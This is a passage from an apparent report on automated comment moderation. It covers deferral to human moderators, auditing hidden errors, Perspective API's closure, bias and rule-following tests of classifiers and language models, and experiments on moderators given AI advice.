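Chow's rule considers how uncertain the software is, but not whether a person would do better. Learning to defer addresses this by training a system to decide which cases to hand over, using records of both its own mistakes and people's. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) defines the aim as minimising the combined loss from both, which for a single comment is:

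$$L = (1-d)\,L_{\text{software}} + d\,L_{\text{person}}$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the system hands the comment to a moderator and 0 if it decides alone. Suppose the software is wrong 20% of the time on both sarcastic comments about local politics and insults in gaming slang, while the newspaper's moderators are wrong on 5% of the sarcastic comments and 30% of the insults. A rule based only on the software's uncertainty would treat both kinds alike. A system that had learned to defer would send the sarcastic comments to moderators and decide on the insults itself. *AI, Meet Human* uses satire as an example of material that humans should judge better, because they understand context and implied meanings.

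A developer can train the classifier first and the deferral rule afterwards, or train both together. Training them together lets the classifier concentrate on comments that people handle badly. Both methods need examples with a moderator's decision and a correct label. For grey-area comments, the "correct" label may just be another moderator's decision. The system would then learn to send comments to people who tend to agree with whoever labelled the data, which helps consistency but does not make the decisions right.

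### Errors that never enter the records

Learning to defer also requires examples of comments that the software would normally handle alone, but moderators have not judged those comments. This selective-labels problem arises because people review and label only the posts that the software selects for them, a process Lykouris and Weng call selective sampling.

In the example with $r = 1$, moderators review 900 comments a day, and the site can compare the software's scores with their decisions on each one. The site's records may look excellent, but they omit the 90 missed violations and 10 wrongful removals among the other 9,100 comments, except those that readers report or commenters appeal. Barnoy's AOL data had the same limitation.

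These hidden errors can also affect the next version of the software. If the developer treats every published comment as acceptable, the 90 missed violations, including the 45 sarcastic or coded ones, enter the training data with the wrong label. The new model may then score such comments as even safer. Leaving out unreviewed comments avoids the false labels, but it also leaves few examples of insults that the old model scored as safe.

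Checking disagreements between people and software solves only part of the problem, because a disagreement can be found only if a person has judged the comment. Poynter (2017) described how engineers trained ModBot, the Washington Post's moderation software. When ModBot and human moderators disagreed about a comment, the engineers sent it to a moderator for review and then fed it back into ModBot. This is a sensible way to correct known mistakes.

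### What random audits can find

A site can look for hidden errors by having moderators judge a random sample of the comments that the software handled alone. The moderators should not see the software's score or decision. Because each of these comments has a known chance of selection, even a small sample lets the site estimate how often the software gets them wrong, which thousands of ordinary reviews cannot do.

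Suppose moderators audit 50 of the 9,000 automatically published comments each day. After 30 days, they have checked 1,500 comments and found 15 violations. The estimated violation rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 1.6%. This means about 50 to 150 missed violations a day, which is imprecise but good enough to show whether the site has a serious problem. The audit adds less than 6% to the moderators' 900 daily reviews.

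A smaller audit can be falsely reassuring. If moderators check 300 comments and find no violations, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is still about 1%, so the site could be missing 90 violations a day.

Automatically removed comments need a separate audit. If moderators check ten of these a day for 30 days and find 30 wrongful removals, the estimated rate is 10%, with an interval of about 7% to 14%.

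Because violations are rare among published comments, even a small error rate can make auditors overstate how many the software missed. Suppose they catch all 15 violations among the 1,500 published comments but also wrongly mark 5% of the permitted ones. They will report about 89 violations, of which 74 are false alarms, and the software will appear to have missed about six times as many as it did. A second moderator should therefore judge every comment that the first marks as a violation, without knowing the first decision. If the two disagree, the site should record the comment as disputed, not as a software error.

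An audit of this size would include only about ten of the sarcastic or coded insults a month. Those might alert the staff to the problem, but they would be too few to train a better classifier. The site could sample more heavily where it expects such comments, for example by auditing 2% of comments on politics and 0.2% of those on sport. To estimate the overall error rate, it would count each violation in the politics sample as 50 and each in the sport sample as 500.

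Lykouris and Weng object that setting aside a fixed amount of staff time for labelling can waste it, because the number of incoming posts fluctuates. Their algorithm sends an extra post for review when a human label would be especially useful for future decisions, and allows only one such post in the queue at a time. This improves the software more efficiently but is less suitable for measuring how often it is wrong. The algorithm chooses posts by its own estimate of uncertainty, so it may never select a sarcastic post that the software has misclassified with high confidence.

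## Tests of classifiers and language models on uncivil comments

A publisher can estimate how often its software makes mistakes by auditing a random sample of comments. To learn which features of a comment cause the mistakes, researchers run controlled tests in which they choose the comments and often change only a word or two. Many of the best-known tests date from before 2025 and used older software, so their results apply only to that software unless newer systems produce the same results.

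### How three kinds of software handle one joke

The reader's joke about the bus plan was: "Another triumph from our genius mayor. Could somebody lend him a calculator?"

A word filter lets the joke through, as in the Coral example, because its list probably contains none of the words. If the site added "genius" to the list after the mayor's supporters complained, the filter would also catch sincere praise for a pianist. Moderators can at least explain such mistakes easily, because they can see which word caused them.

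Developers train a classifier on comments that people have rated, adjusting the numbers inside the model until its scores come close to the ratings. To score the joke, the classifier turns its words into numbers and combines them. If most of the training comments containing "triumph" and "genius" were sincere praise, the joke will probably score low. The classifier never receives the site's rules, so a site that decides to ban mockery of politicians may have to retrain it.

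A language model receives written instructions together with the comment. Some models write out a verdict and a reason. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, instead returns the probability that a comment breaks the policy in its instructions. As Chance and Chang (2026) explain in *Policy Over Purpose*, this probability comes from the scores the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its answer:

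$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the score for "Yes" is one point lower than the score for "No", $p$ is about 0.27, so the joke stays up at a threshold of 0.5.

The publisher can change a language model's decisions by rewriting its instructions. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for moderation under changing rules, includes a rule set for comments on news livestreams. These rules forbid hatred based on nationality, religion or sexual orientation, among other things, but not insults in general, and they allow anything they do not list. The joke and "our moron of a mayor" would presumably both stay up. The benchmark's rules for shopping reviews do forbid insults. A language model that followed both sets of rules would treat the same insult differently on the two sites, whereas a toxicity classifier would give it the same score on both.

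### Perspective API from launch to closure

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017, building on a collaboration with Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, attribute the API's success partly to timing and convenience. It was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. The New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day.

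Perspective learned from comments labelled by human raters, whose instructions did not match the definition Jigsaw gave to users. Under that definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive people away, but the raters could label a comment toxic if it met either condition. A rater could therefore have called the joke about the mayor toxic because it was rude, even if they thought it would drive nobody away.

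The scores also can't be read directly as probabilities. Jigsaw normalised them on a set of comments of which half were toxic. Even if a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that set (odds of 4 to 1), the same score would mean only about a 17% chance (odds of 4 to 19) on a site where 5% of comments are toxic. This makes Coral's old default of holding comments at 0.8 easier to defend. If toxicity were the same as breaking the site's rules, the setting would imply that missing a violation is nearly six times as bad as reviewing a comment, rather than 1.25 times.

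Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a full record of changes, so publishers had little control over what its scores meant from one year to the next. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which researchers rescored a standard set of text prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by about half. A newspaper that kept the same threshold could therefore have sent fewer comments to its moderators. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, a limit missing from its published documentation. Insults after that point didn't affect the score unless the site split the comment up first.

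Researchers depended on Perspective even more than publishers did. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to grade the output of language models in 61 of them and to filter training text for such models in 29. If the tool wrongly treats a group's speech as toxic, filtering removes that speech from the training data, and grading the model with the same tool does not reveal the gap. Some of the language models that now replace Perspective may therefore have inherited its weaknesses.

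The paper argues for tools that researchers own and govern themselves, so it emphasizes Perspective's faults. It acknowledges that Jigsaw published more about those faults than its competitors did about theirs. It also cites real-world tests in which Perspective detected hate speech poorly but still did better than academic models.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and is offering no direct help with migration. It says that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. Hartmann and colleagues examine several possible replacements:

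| Replacement | Who defines a violation | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detoxify, a free classifier | Jigsaw, through the labels used in training | Covers seven languages and scores swearing as toxic whatever its intent |
| OpenAI's moderation service | OpenAI, in thirteen fixed categories | The model can change while its name stays the same |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Whoever writes the instructions | Users often keep no record of changes to the instructions |

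Chance and Chang report that platforms in general are turning to language models, but not which tool any particular newspaper has chosen. A publisher that replaces Perspective cannot keep its old threshold, because a score of 0.8 from Detoxify, for example, does not mean the same as 0.8 from Perspective. Before the service ends, it would be sensible to save Perspective's scores for a sample of old comments, along with the moderators' decisions on them. Staff could then run the new tool on the same comments and compare the results.

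### Dialect and identity terms

Early classifiers learned to treat some groups' ordinary speech as a sign of abuse. In tests that Jigsaw published in 2018, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews two studies from the following year. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to two times more likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in all of them. The labels were part of the problem, because raters who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive.

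The dialect problem persists in classifiers that people can still download. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used model, and found that it scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English. On the model's separate scale for identity-based hate, the ratio was 8.8. These average ratios do not show how many comments a site would wrongly remove, because two low scores can differ by a large factor and both fall below the removal threshold. Ghimire also points out that a site's choice of threshold turns biased scores into unequal treatment.

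*Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found that four language models sometimes changed their classification of a text as hateful or not when clues to the speaker's ethnicity, such as dialect, were added. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech.

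The most careful evidence on newer models comes from *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026). In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four language models from Chinese developers on HateCheck, a set of short English sentences written to expose errors. Many of the sentences follow 421 patterns, each repeated for seven groups, such as women, Muslims and disabled people. Only the name of the group changes, so a difference in how a model classifies the versions cannot come from the rest of the sentence.

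All four models had an average accuracy of at least 95% on hateful and harmless sentences, but two of them missed hateful sentences about women unusually often. Hy4 Preview's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than its average for the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points higher. Researchers reported the same weakness in an older kind of classifier in 2021.

The models' stated reasons suggest why they made these errors. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but treated the same sentence about women as personal dislike of an individual. In Rossini's terms, it reclassified intolerance as incivility. A site relying on that label might still remove the sentence if it forbids all personal attacks, but would leave it up if it allows rudeness and forbids intolerance.

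The models made fewer errors on harmless mentions of a group. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of its false alarms about Black people came from slurs used in a friendly way, which the test includes for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared only matching sentences, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points. The mistake that Jigsaw reported in 2018 seems much rarer in these models, at least on short artificial sentences. Real comments are longer and messier, and models from other developers may behave differently.

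### Quoted and reclaimed slurs

Slurs are difficult for software because people also use them to report abuse or reclaim them as words of friendship or pride. In *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (2024), Boicel described tests of GPT-4 that she called "not scientific". She received a content warning when she typed in a passage from a Malcolm X speech that contained a racial slur, but an explanation when she uploaded a screenshot of the same passage.

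Some newer models still make errors with quotations. In Wang and Song's test, MiniMax M3.1 Flash was wrong about 27 of 173 sentences in which someone quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations sometimes identified the words as a quotation but still counted them against the speaker. A news site that used such a model could remove a reader's complaint about abuse because it quoted the abuse.

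Automated tools seem to do worse on reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang tested four general language models, four moderation systems and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. People from the communities concerned had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement between their judgements and the software's, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. WildGuard, a system designed mainly for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use. Most systems did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

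*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, all from 2024, so its results are less informative about current software than its date suggests. The standard of comparison is also a problem, because the human judgements came from 21 people, recruited through groups for AI researchers, who hardly agreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, was between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on the slur. With another handful of raters, the majority might have reached a different verdict on many of the posts.

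The raters also had to assume that the author belonged to the group in question, while Perspective and some of the other systems received only the text. Part of what looks like misunderstanding may therefore be due to missing information about the author. Moderators at news sites often don't have that information either.

### "You" and the rest of the thread

Few news comments contain slurs, but many contain the word "you". Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the Civil Comments archive, which consists of comments on news articles. Haiku labelled 1.25 million comments and Sonnet a 5% sample. Human raters had already judged each comment without seeing the thread, and Yue and Vance counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did. The table shows how often each labeller flagged comments that were not toxic by this standard:

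| | No "you" | Four or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |

("You" here includes related words such as "your", and Yue and Vance compared the single rater with the majority of the comment's other raters.)

Longer comments tend to contain more of everything, including insults, but the pattern held among comments of similar length. Yue and Vance then replaced "you" with "they" by a fixed rule and retested the models. Haiku's false alarm rate on harmless replies deep in a thread fell from 28.4% to 19.5%, so the pronoun alone caused about a third of those false alarms. For example, Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they".

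It is sometimes reasonable for software to treat "you" as relevant. For example, r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness does not cover public figures, so the joke about the mayor would be more likely to break it if he joined the thread and a reader offered to lend "you" a calculator. But a recommendation to read an article breaks no rule, with or without "you".

Some of Haiku's supposed errors are disputable. Haiku flagged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" as toxic, and many moderators would too, though none of the raters did. Yue and Vance argue that the models are not detecting real abuse that the raters missed, partly because the bias appears even when no rater objected to anything. That reason is not conclusive, since no rater called the lead-paint comment toxic either. The pronoun test is more persuasive, because Haiku stopped flagging the comment when "you" became "they",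 although the insult was just as strong.

The effect on a moderator's workload could be large. On the 5% sample, Haiku flagged about 65% of the toxic comments and 19% of the others. Since only 7.5% of the comments were toxic, nearly four in five of Haiku's flags would have been false alarms by the raters' standard. A publisher could ask the model for a numerical toxicity rating and flag only the comments with the highest ratings. In Yue and Vance's tests, this reduced the bias but did not remove it.

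In *Context Matters* (2025), four classifiers became substantially better at recognising abusive replies on Twitter when they also received information about the tweet being answered. Those classifiers had been trained on examples that included this context. Language models that receive it only in their instructions may not use it well. Without the parent comment, Haiku's flagging rate rose by 1.29 percentage points more per level of reply than the raters' labelling rate. When Yue and Vance included the parent comment, the difference grew to 1.59 points.

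Context had the opposite effect on people. The original raters, who saw the replies alone, called 7.2% of one set toxic, while a different group who could also see the parent comment called 1.2% toxic. Some of that gap may come from using different people, but it is large enough to cast doubt on any test in which raters judged replies in isolation. The software would need the article about the buses to judge the joke about the mayor, since even the parent comment would not help much.

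### Implicit abuse and other languages

Classifiers can also miss insults that contain no offensive words. In Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit, all five commercial services missed too much implicit hate, which relies on coded messages. They also flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much speech that countered hate. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. Both errors are to be expected from software that relies more on words than on the writer's purpose in using them.

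These results support the Vienna moderators' doubts about software. But the audit covered hate speech against groups, and a joke about a politician's arithmetic is a different kind of implicit insult. A model has to connect the calculator with the budget to detect the insult. Current language models may well make that connection but still misjudge whether the site would want the joke removed.

Tests in English can also miss failures in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues, in their paper on Perspective, cite 2021 research in which the tool scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. At a threshold of 0.8, a site would have held the English insult and published the Hindi one. A 2025 study found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A publisher that used one threshold for its German and English editions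 could therefore have held back more harmless comments in German than in English.

Some places may have no specialised classifier to test. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) compares Perspective and GPT-5.1 with freely available classifiers in several languages. The study used five classifiers for English but only one each for Indonesian, Portuguese and Turkish, and found none for Kenya. A general language model can accept comments in almost any language, but it may not understand local insults.

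### What the raters were asked

All these tests compare software with human judgements, which can change with the wording of the question raters are asked. Suppose a site allows insults to politicians. Most raters would probably say that the joke about the mayor is disrespectful, but the same people should say no if asked whether it breaks the site's rules. A classifier trained on their answers about disrespect would remove comments that the site wants to keep.

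Röttger and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches to labelling data, descriptive and prescriptive. Descriptive labelling invites raters to give their own views, which helps show how opinions differ. Prescriptive labelling asks them to apply one set of rules consistently, which is closer to a moderator's job. Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) tested the difference in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*. People who only described features of an item, such as whether a text contained offensive language, identified more violations than people who decided whether it broke the rule. Software trained on the descriptions was also harsher.

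A mismatch of this kind explains some of the errors in Wang and Song's test. All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. Of the 26, 24 were abuse of individuals or of targets outside the protected groups, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels these non-hateful because they don't attack a protected group, but the models classified them as hateful, in line with a broader definition. A publisher that forbids personal attacks would want to catch most of them, even though the benchmark counts them as false positives.

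Combining several raters' answers into one label causes a further loss of information. About two-thirds of the comments in Yue and Vance's data had four raters, and two votes were enough to make a comment toxic. Suppose a quarter of all readers would call the joke about the mayor toxic. The chance that at least two of four randomly chosen raters would do so is:

$$1 - 0.75^4 - 4 \times 0.25 \times 0.75^3 \approx 0.26$$

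The joke would therefore be labelled "toxic" about a quarter of the time, depending on who happened to rate it. If readers were evenly split, it would be labelled "toxic" 69% of the time. The raters could also answer "hard to say", but Yue and Vance's rule counts that answer as "not toxic", so the label doesn't record the doubt that might have identified a borderline comment.

A majority of raters can also consistently outvote the people a comment affects most. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* summarises a 2022 study of how raters' own attitudes affected their labels. Those who held more racist views tended to overlook toxicity in anti-Black posts but to see it in posts written in African American English. Adding more raters with the same beliefs would make the labels more stable without making them fairer.

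*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) proposed a way to keep minority judgements. Its system predicts how each rater would judge a comment, and the operator then chooses a jury of raters. A site might, for example, give women half the seats when the software assesses comments about women. The operator still has to decide whose judgement counts, but the system makes that decision visible. The low agreement among the raters in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* also suggests that a few members of a group should not be expected to speak for the rest.

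### Whether models follow written rules

Language models seem to solve part of the labelling problem because a site can give them its rules directly. Researchers have tried this since at least 2023, when *Watch Your Language* tested models given the rules of 95 subreddits. But a model may already have a standard for what is unacceptable, and may keep applying it even after receiving the site's rules.

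*Alignment Inertia* (2026) includes two policies that are useful for testing whether a model follows a site's rules. The permissive policy removes only posts that explicitly dehumanise people because of a protected characteristic, such as religion. The strict one removes anything that someone could consider disrespectful to any person, and tells the model to remove a post when in doubt. The joke about the mayor is clearly allowed under the first policy and probably not under the second, so a model that gave the same answer under both would be disregarding the site's choice of policy.

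Other tests suggest that models follow some instructions and neglect others. Wang and Song gave their four models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. Hy4's excess of missed violations against women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which could be chance. The model followed the definition closely on immigrants, whom the definition did not mention. Its excess for that group rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and it sometimes explained that immigrants were not on the list. A publisher that gives a model a list of protected groups should therefore expect it to miss more violations against a group left off the list, even if a human moderator would have protected that group anyway.

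In Chance and Chang's test, giving the models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the raters' judgements but made Llama 3 worse. After a similar change, ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute this to the model becoming more lenient overall. That explanation is slightly harsh, because the average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and only 0.06 for derogatory ones, though a site using the model would still miss more real abuse than before.

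The models' explanations changed more consistently than their decisions. When the instructions included the definitions, the models repeated words from those definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride". An explanation that echoes the site's policy will sound convincing to a moderator, but it is weak evidence that the model applied the policy correctly.

Examples may sometimes help where definitions do not. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two systems, Jev and Laya, which accept written rules but return a choice or a probability rather than text. For each new comment, they could also supply the five most similar past cases and the decisions on them, much as the New York Times moderators used colleagues' rulings as precedents. The past cases generally helped Jev choose the right rule. With Laya, they often changed how many comments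 it flagged without making it better at telling violations from permitted comments.

Two models may also apply the same rules differently. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that earlier studies found marked disagreement between language models judging the same content. Switching suppliers can therefore change how comments are moderated, even if the publisher keeps the same instructions.

### Dilemmas without a correct answer

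Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, used a test that needed no correct answer. He created 210,000 artificial social media posts that varied in slurs, swearing, topic, author and popularity. Each of 1,854 Americans saw 15 pairs of posts and chose the one in each pair more likely to violate a hate speech policy based on that of X, formerly Twitter. Six language models that write out their reasoning before answering did the same task.

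When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 31% longer to decide, and the models used 51% to 306% more reasoning. In these cases, one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, more often mentioned the topic, the replies and the number of likes. Like the people, the models seem to have used the slur to decide when they could, and otherwise looked for other differences.

Agreement between people and models also fell on the harder choices. When one post was far more offensive than the other, a model chose the same post as the person in 84% to 97% of pairs. In the 20% of pairs that a model reasoned about longest, agreement was only 51% to 63%, where chance would give 50%. Only one person judged each pair, and two people might have agreed just as rarely, so the low agreement does not show that the models chose badly.

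Davidson suggests that a site could use the length of a model's reasoning to find comments that need human review. This seems more promising for identifying difficult kinds of comment than difficult individual comments. The correlation between people's decision times and the length of the models' reasoning was between 0.85 and 0.93 when he averaged over pairs with the same combination of slurs, but no more than 0.19 for single decisions. The posts in his experiment were also visibly similar, so the difficulty was easy to see. A model that mistakes the joke about the mayor for praise may approve it after very little reasoning, in which case this method would miss it.

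A model's stated confidence is not always a reliable guide to its mistakes. In Wang and Song's test, it was a good guide for GLM and DeepSeek, but MiniMax reported confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors. A site that sent only low-confidence comments to moderators would have missed most of MiniMax's errors.

Most benchmarks, unlike Davidson's experiment, give each comment a single correct label. That works for a death threat or a harmless recommendation, because nearly everyone would agree on the label. On grey-area comments, the score measures only how often the model agreed with whoever supplied the labels. This limitation applies to the six language models' low scores on disputed Reddit comments.

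Tests that change one word can reveal more about how models handle difficult comments because they do not depend on knowing the right decision. A model has no good reason to treat "I really can't stand women like you" differently from the same sentence about trans people, whether or not the comment should stay up. A publisher could run similar tests on its own comments, for example by changing the party of the politician in a joke.

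To find out whether a model judges grey-area comments well enough, a publisher would need several of its moderators to judge the same grey-area comments from its site independently, with the article and thread in front of them. It could then measure how often each moderator agrees with the majority of the others, and how often the model agrees with the majority of the moderators. If the typical figure for moderators is 75% and the model's is 73%, the model is doing about as well as a person, although its error rate on a benchmark would be 27%.

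## Experiments on reviewers who see AI advice

Even if software judges borderline comments about as well as a moderator, its advice may not improve moderators' decisions. Moderators may ignore the advice, make mistakes by following it, or reach the same decisions faster. Experiments can distinguish these outcomes by giving reviewers advice on some comments but not others. Few researchers have run such experiments with professional moderators.

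### Twenty-five Snapchat moderators

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested whether explanations make professional moderators faster. They recruited 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat, each of whom judged whether 2,400 English posts from a public research dataset broke the platform's policies.

The moderators saw 800 posts in each of three displays. The first showed only the post. The second added the policy rule the post had supposedly broken, in standard wording that did not refer to the post. The third highlighted the relevant words and labelled how they related to the policy. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, it would label "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

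Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post. The labelled highlights saved them 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, and the policy text saved nothing:

| | Policy text | Labelled highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who became faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators with no significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators who became slower | 7 | 3 |
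| Said they used the explanations consistently | 2 | 15 |
| Said they used them only when in doubt | 20 | 8 |
| Said they ignored them | 3 | 2 |

Over 800 posts, or about four hours' work, the highlights would save about 18 minutes. The statistical uncertainty range for the average saving is about 0.7 to 2 seconds per post. The range is probably wider for moderators elsewhere, because the analysis assumed that the highlights saved everyone the same time. That seems unlikely given how much the 25 moderators differed.

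The difference between the displays makes sense because an experienced moderator gains little from rereading a familiar rule, whereas the highlights show which words matter. In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 25 participants preferred the highlights. The benefit may be smaller for grey-area comments, which often contain no such words. In the joke about the mayor and the calculator, a label on "genius" would help only if it marked the praise as insincere.

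All three moderators who became slower with the highlights had seen that display first. Nearly half of the 25 moderators said that the posts differed from those they usually moderated, so they may have needed time to adjust. The researchers varied the order of the displays, so this adjustment is unlikely to explain the average time saved.

People prepared the explanations because the best program available for producing such labels had an F1 score of about 53%, and Calabrese and colleagues wanted to measure the value of mostly correct explanations. They simulated some errors by including in each display 10% of posts that broke no rule and another 10% that broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation if the display included explanations. The saving of 1.34 seconds is therefore an estimate of what very good software could achieve. Even at this error rate, some moderators complained about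 the inaccuracies. Current language models may produce better labels than the older program, but a publisher would have to check their accuracy before expecting the same saving.

The moderators' accuracy did not change significantly with either kind of explanation, even on the posts that broke no rule or had a wrong explanation. With no explanation, individual accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%. These figures measure agreement with crowd workers' labels, so the professionals may have been right in some of the cases counted as errors.

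The mix of posts also matters. Since 90% of them broke the rules, moderators who accepted every flag would have scored 90%. On the site in the earlier example, where 5% of comments break the rules, moderators who did the same would be wrong about more than half of the flagged comments. The separate check on harmless posts is reassuring, but the experiment did not test how moderators behave when most flags are false alarms.

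### Hints that add information

Faster decisions are useful to a publisher with a long queue, but advice can also help moderators notice something they would have missed. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to give this kind of advice. Given a text and an existing decision about it, the model looks for features of the text that the decision does not seem to reflect.

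They define the value of a hint as the improvement in the best achievable result when the decision-maker has the hint as well as the existing decision. If the goal is accuracy, this is:

$$V = \text{best accuracy with decision and hint} - \text{best accuracy with decision alone}$$

Suppose a first reviewer has approved 100 comments, of which 30 break the rules. Without more information, the best policy is to keep them all, which is right 70 times. A hint that a comment may be sarcastic appears on 40 of them, including 24 of the violations. Removing those 40 and keeping the rest gives 24 correct removals and 54 correct approvals, or 78 correct decisions. The hint therefore raises accuracy by eight percentage points. If only 18 of the 40 comments with the hint broke the rules, the hint would still be associated with violations, but removing those comments would be wrong more often than right,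 so the hint would not improve accuracy.

In a preregistered experiment, 232 Americans recruited online each judged 28 conversations between a person and a chatbot. They had to say whether the final response was toxic, and earned a small bonus for each answer that matched the majority of a larger group of raters. For every conversation, they also saw a label from one demographic group of raters, Asian millennial women with at least a college degree. The researchers chose this group because it was the largest. Each participant received four kinds of help, for seven conversations each:

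| Help in addition to the existing label | Accuracy | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.8% | 46.0% to 53.9% |
| A model's bare verdict, "toxic" or "not toxic" | 48.2% | 43.8% to 52.3% |
| Features found by HypotheSAEs | 48.0% | 44.0% to 51.9% |
| Hints from ComplLLM | 60.9% | 56.7% to 65.1% |

The HypotheSAEs method finds features associated with toxicity, such as explicit insults, without accounting for what the existing label reflects. Each of ComplLLM's hints named a feature, such as promoting violence, and included a short excerpt and a one-sentence explanation.

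Only the ComplLLM hints improved accuracy. Guo and colleagues attribute this to training the model to add information. The excerpt and explanation may also have helped, since they gave participants something to check in the text. A fairer comparison would present both kinds of features in the same format.

Showing participants only the verdict did not help them, although it came from the system that, in theory, offered the most useful information. They seem to have given good advice too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. Elsewhere in the paper, the existing label matched the majority 84.7% of the time, so participants who copied it would have scored far above 50%, unless the conversations in the experiment were unusually difficult. Participants' actual accuracy was well below 84.7%, even with the best hints.

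The experiment is only partly relevant to comment moderation. Participants judged chatbots and predicted a majority opinion instead of applying a site's rules, and the paper records no moderation experience among them. But like the Snapchat moderators, they benefited more from help that referred to specific parts of the text than from a general label. They became more accurate, whereas the Snapchat moderators worked faster with no measured change in accuracy.

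### Persuasive explanations of wrong advice

An explanation can also make bad advice more convincing. Wang and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Calabrese and colleagues, found that wrong free-text explanations from a language model could persuade people to change their minds about whether a post contained hate speech.

The participants were crowd workers, and other research has found that people without professional experience often change their judgement of a post's toxicity over time, even without new information. Some of the changes might have happened anyway. Calabrese and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when they gave professionals wrong explanations, perhaps because the professionals knew the policy well. The format may also have mattered, since a moderator can quickly check a wrongly labelled phrase against the post, while a fluent paragraph can make the wrong decision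 seem plausible.

To find this risk, a publisher would have to include wrong explanations in a test and count how often moderators followed them, rather than ask moderators whether the explanations were clear. For example, the software might say that "calculator" in the joke about the mayor mocks a disability. A moderator who has not read the article about the bus budget could find that convincing.

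### Automation bias in a test with emissions figures

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on how people check AI suggestions, with 2,784 participants recruited online. The task involved company reports, not comments. Participants looked at tables from the reports and decided whether a greenhouse gas emissions figure attributed to an AI was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

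The choice of task made mistakes easy to count, because each figure was either right or wrong under written rules. Participants checked ten figures, and the researchers analysed the last seven, four of which were wrong. How often participants caught an error depended on its type:

| Error in the suggested figure | Caught |
| --- | --- |
| Misspelled or invented figure, such as confused digits | 82% |
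| Figure from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke one of the reporting rules | 31% |

In another case, the suggested figure was correct, but participants had to understand a technical distinction to see why. Only 21% accepted it.

Reviewers therefore did worst when they had to understand the rules to check the suggestion. If moderation works the same way, reviewers will easily correct software that removes the word "entrenched" for containing "tren", but will less reliably correct it when it mistakes an insult to a politician's policies for a personal attack. Professional moderators know their rules better than these participants knew emissions accounting, so the gap may be smaller for them.

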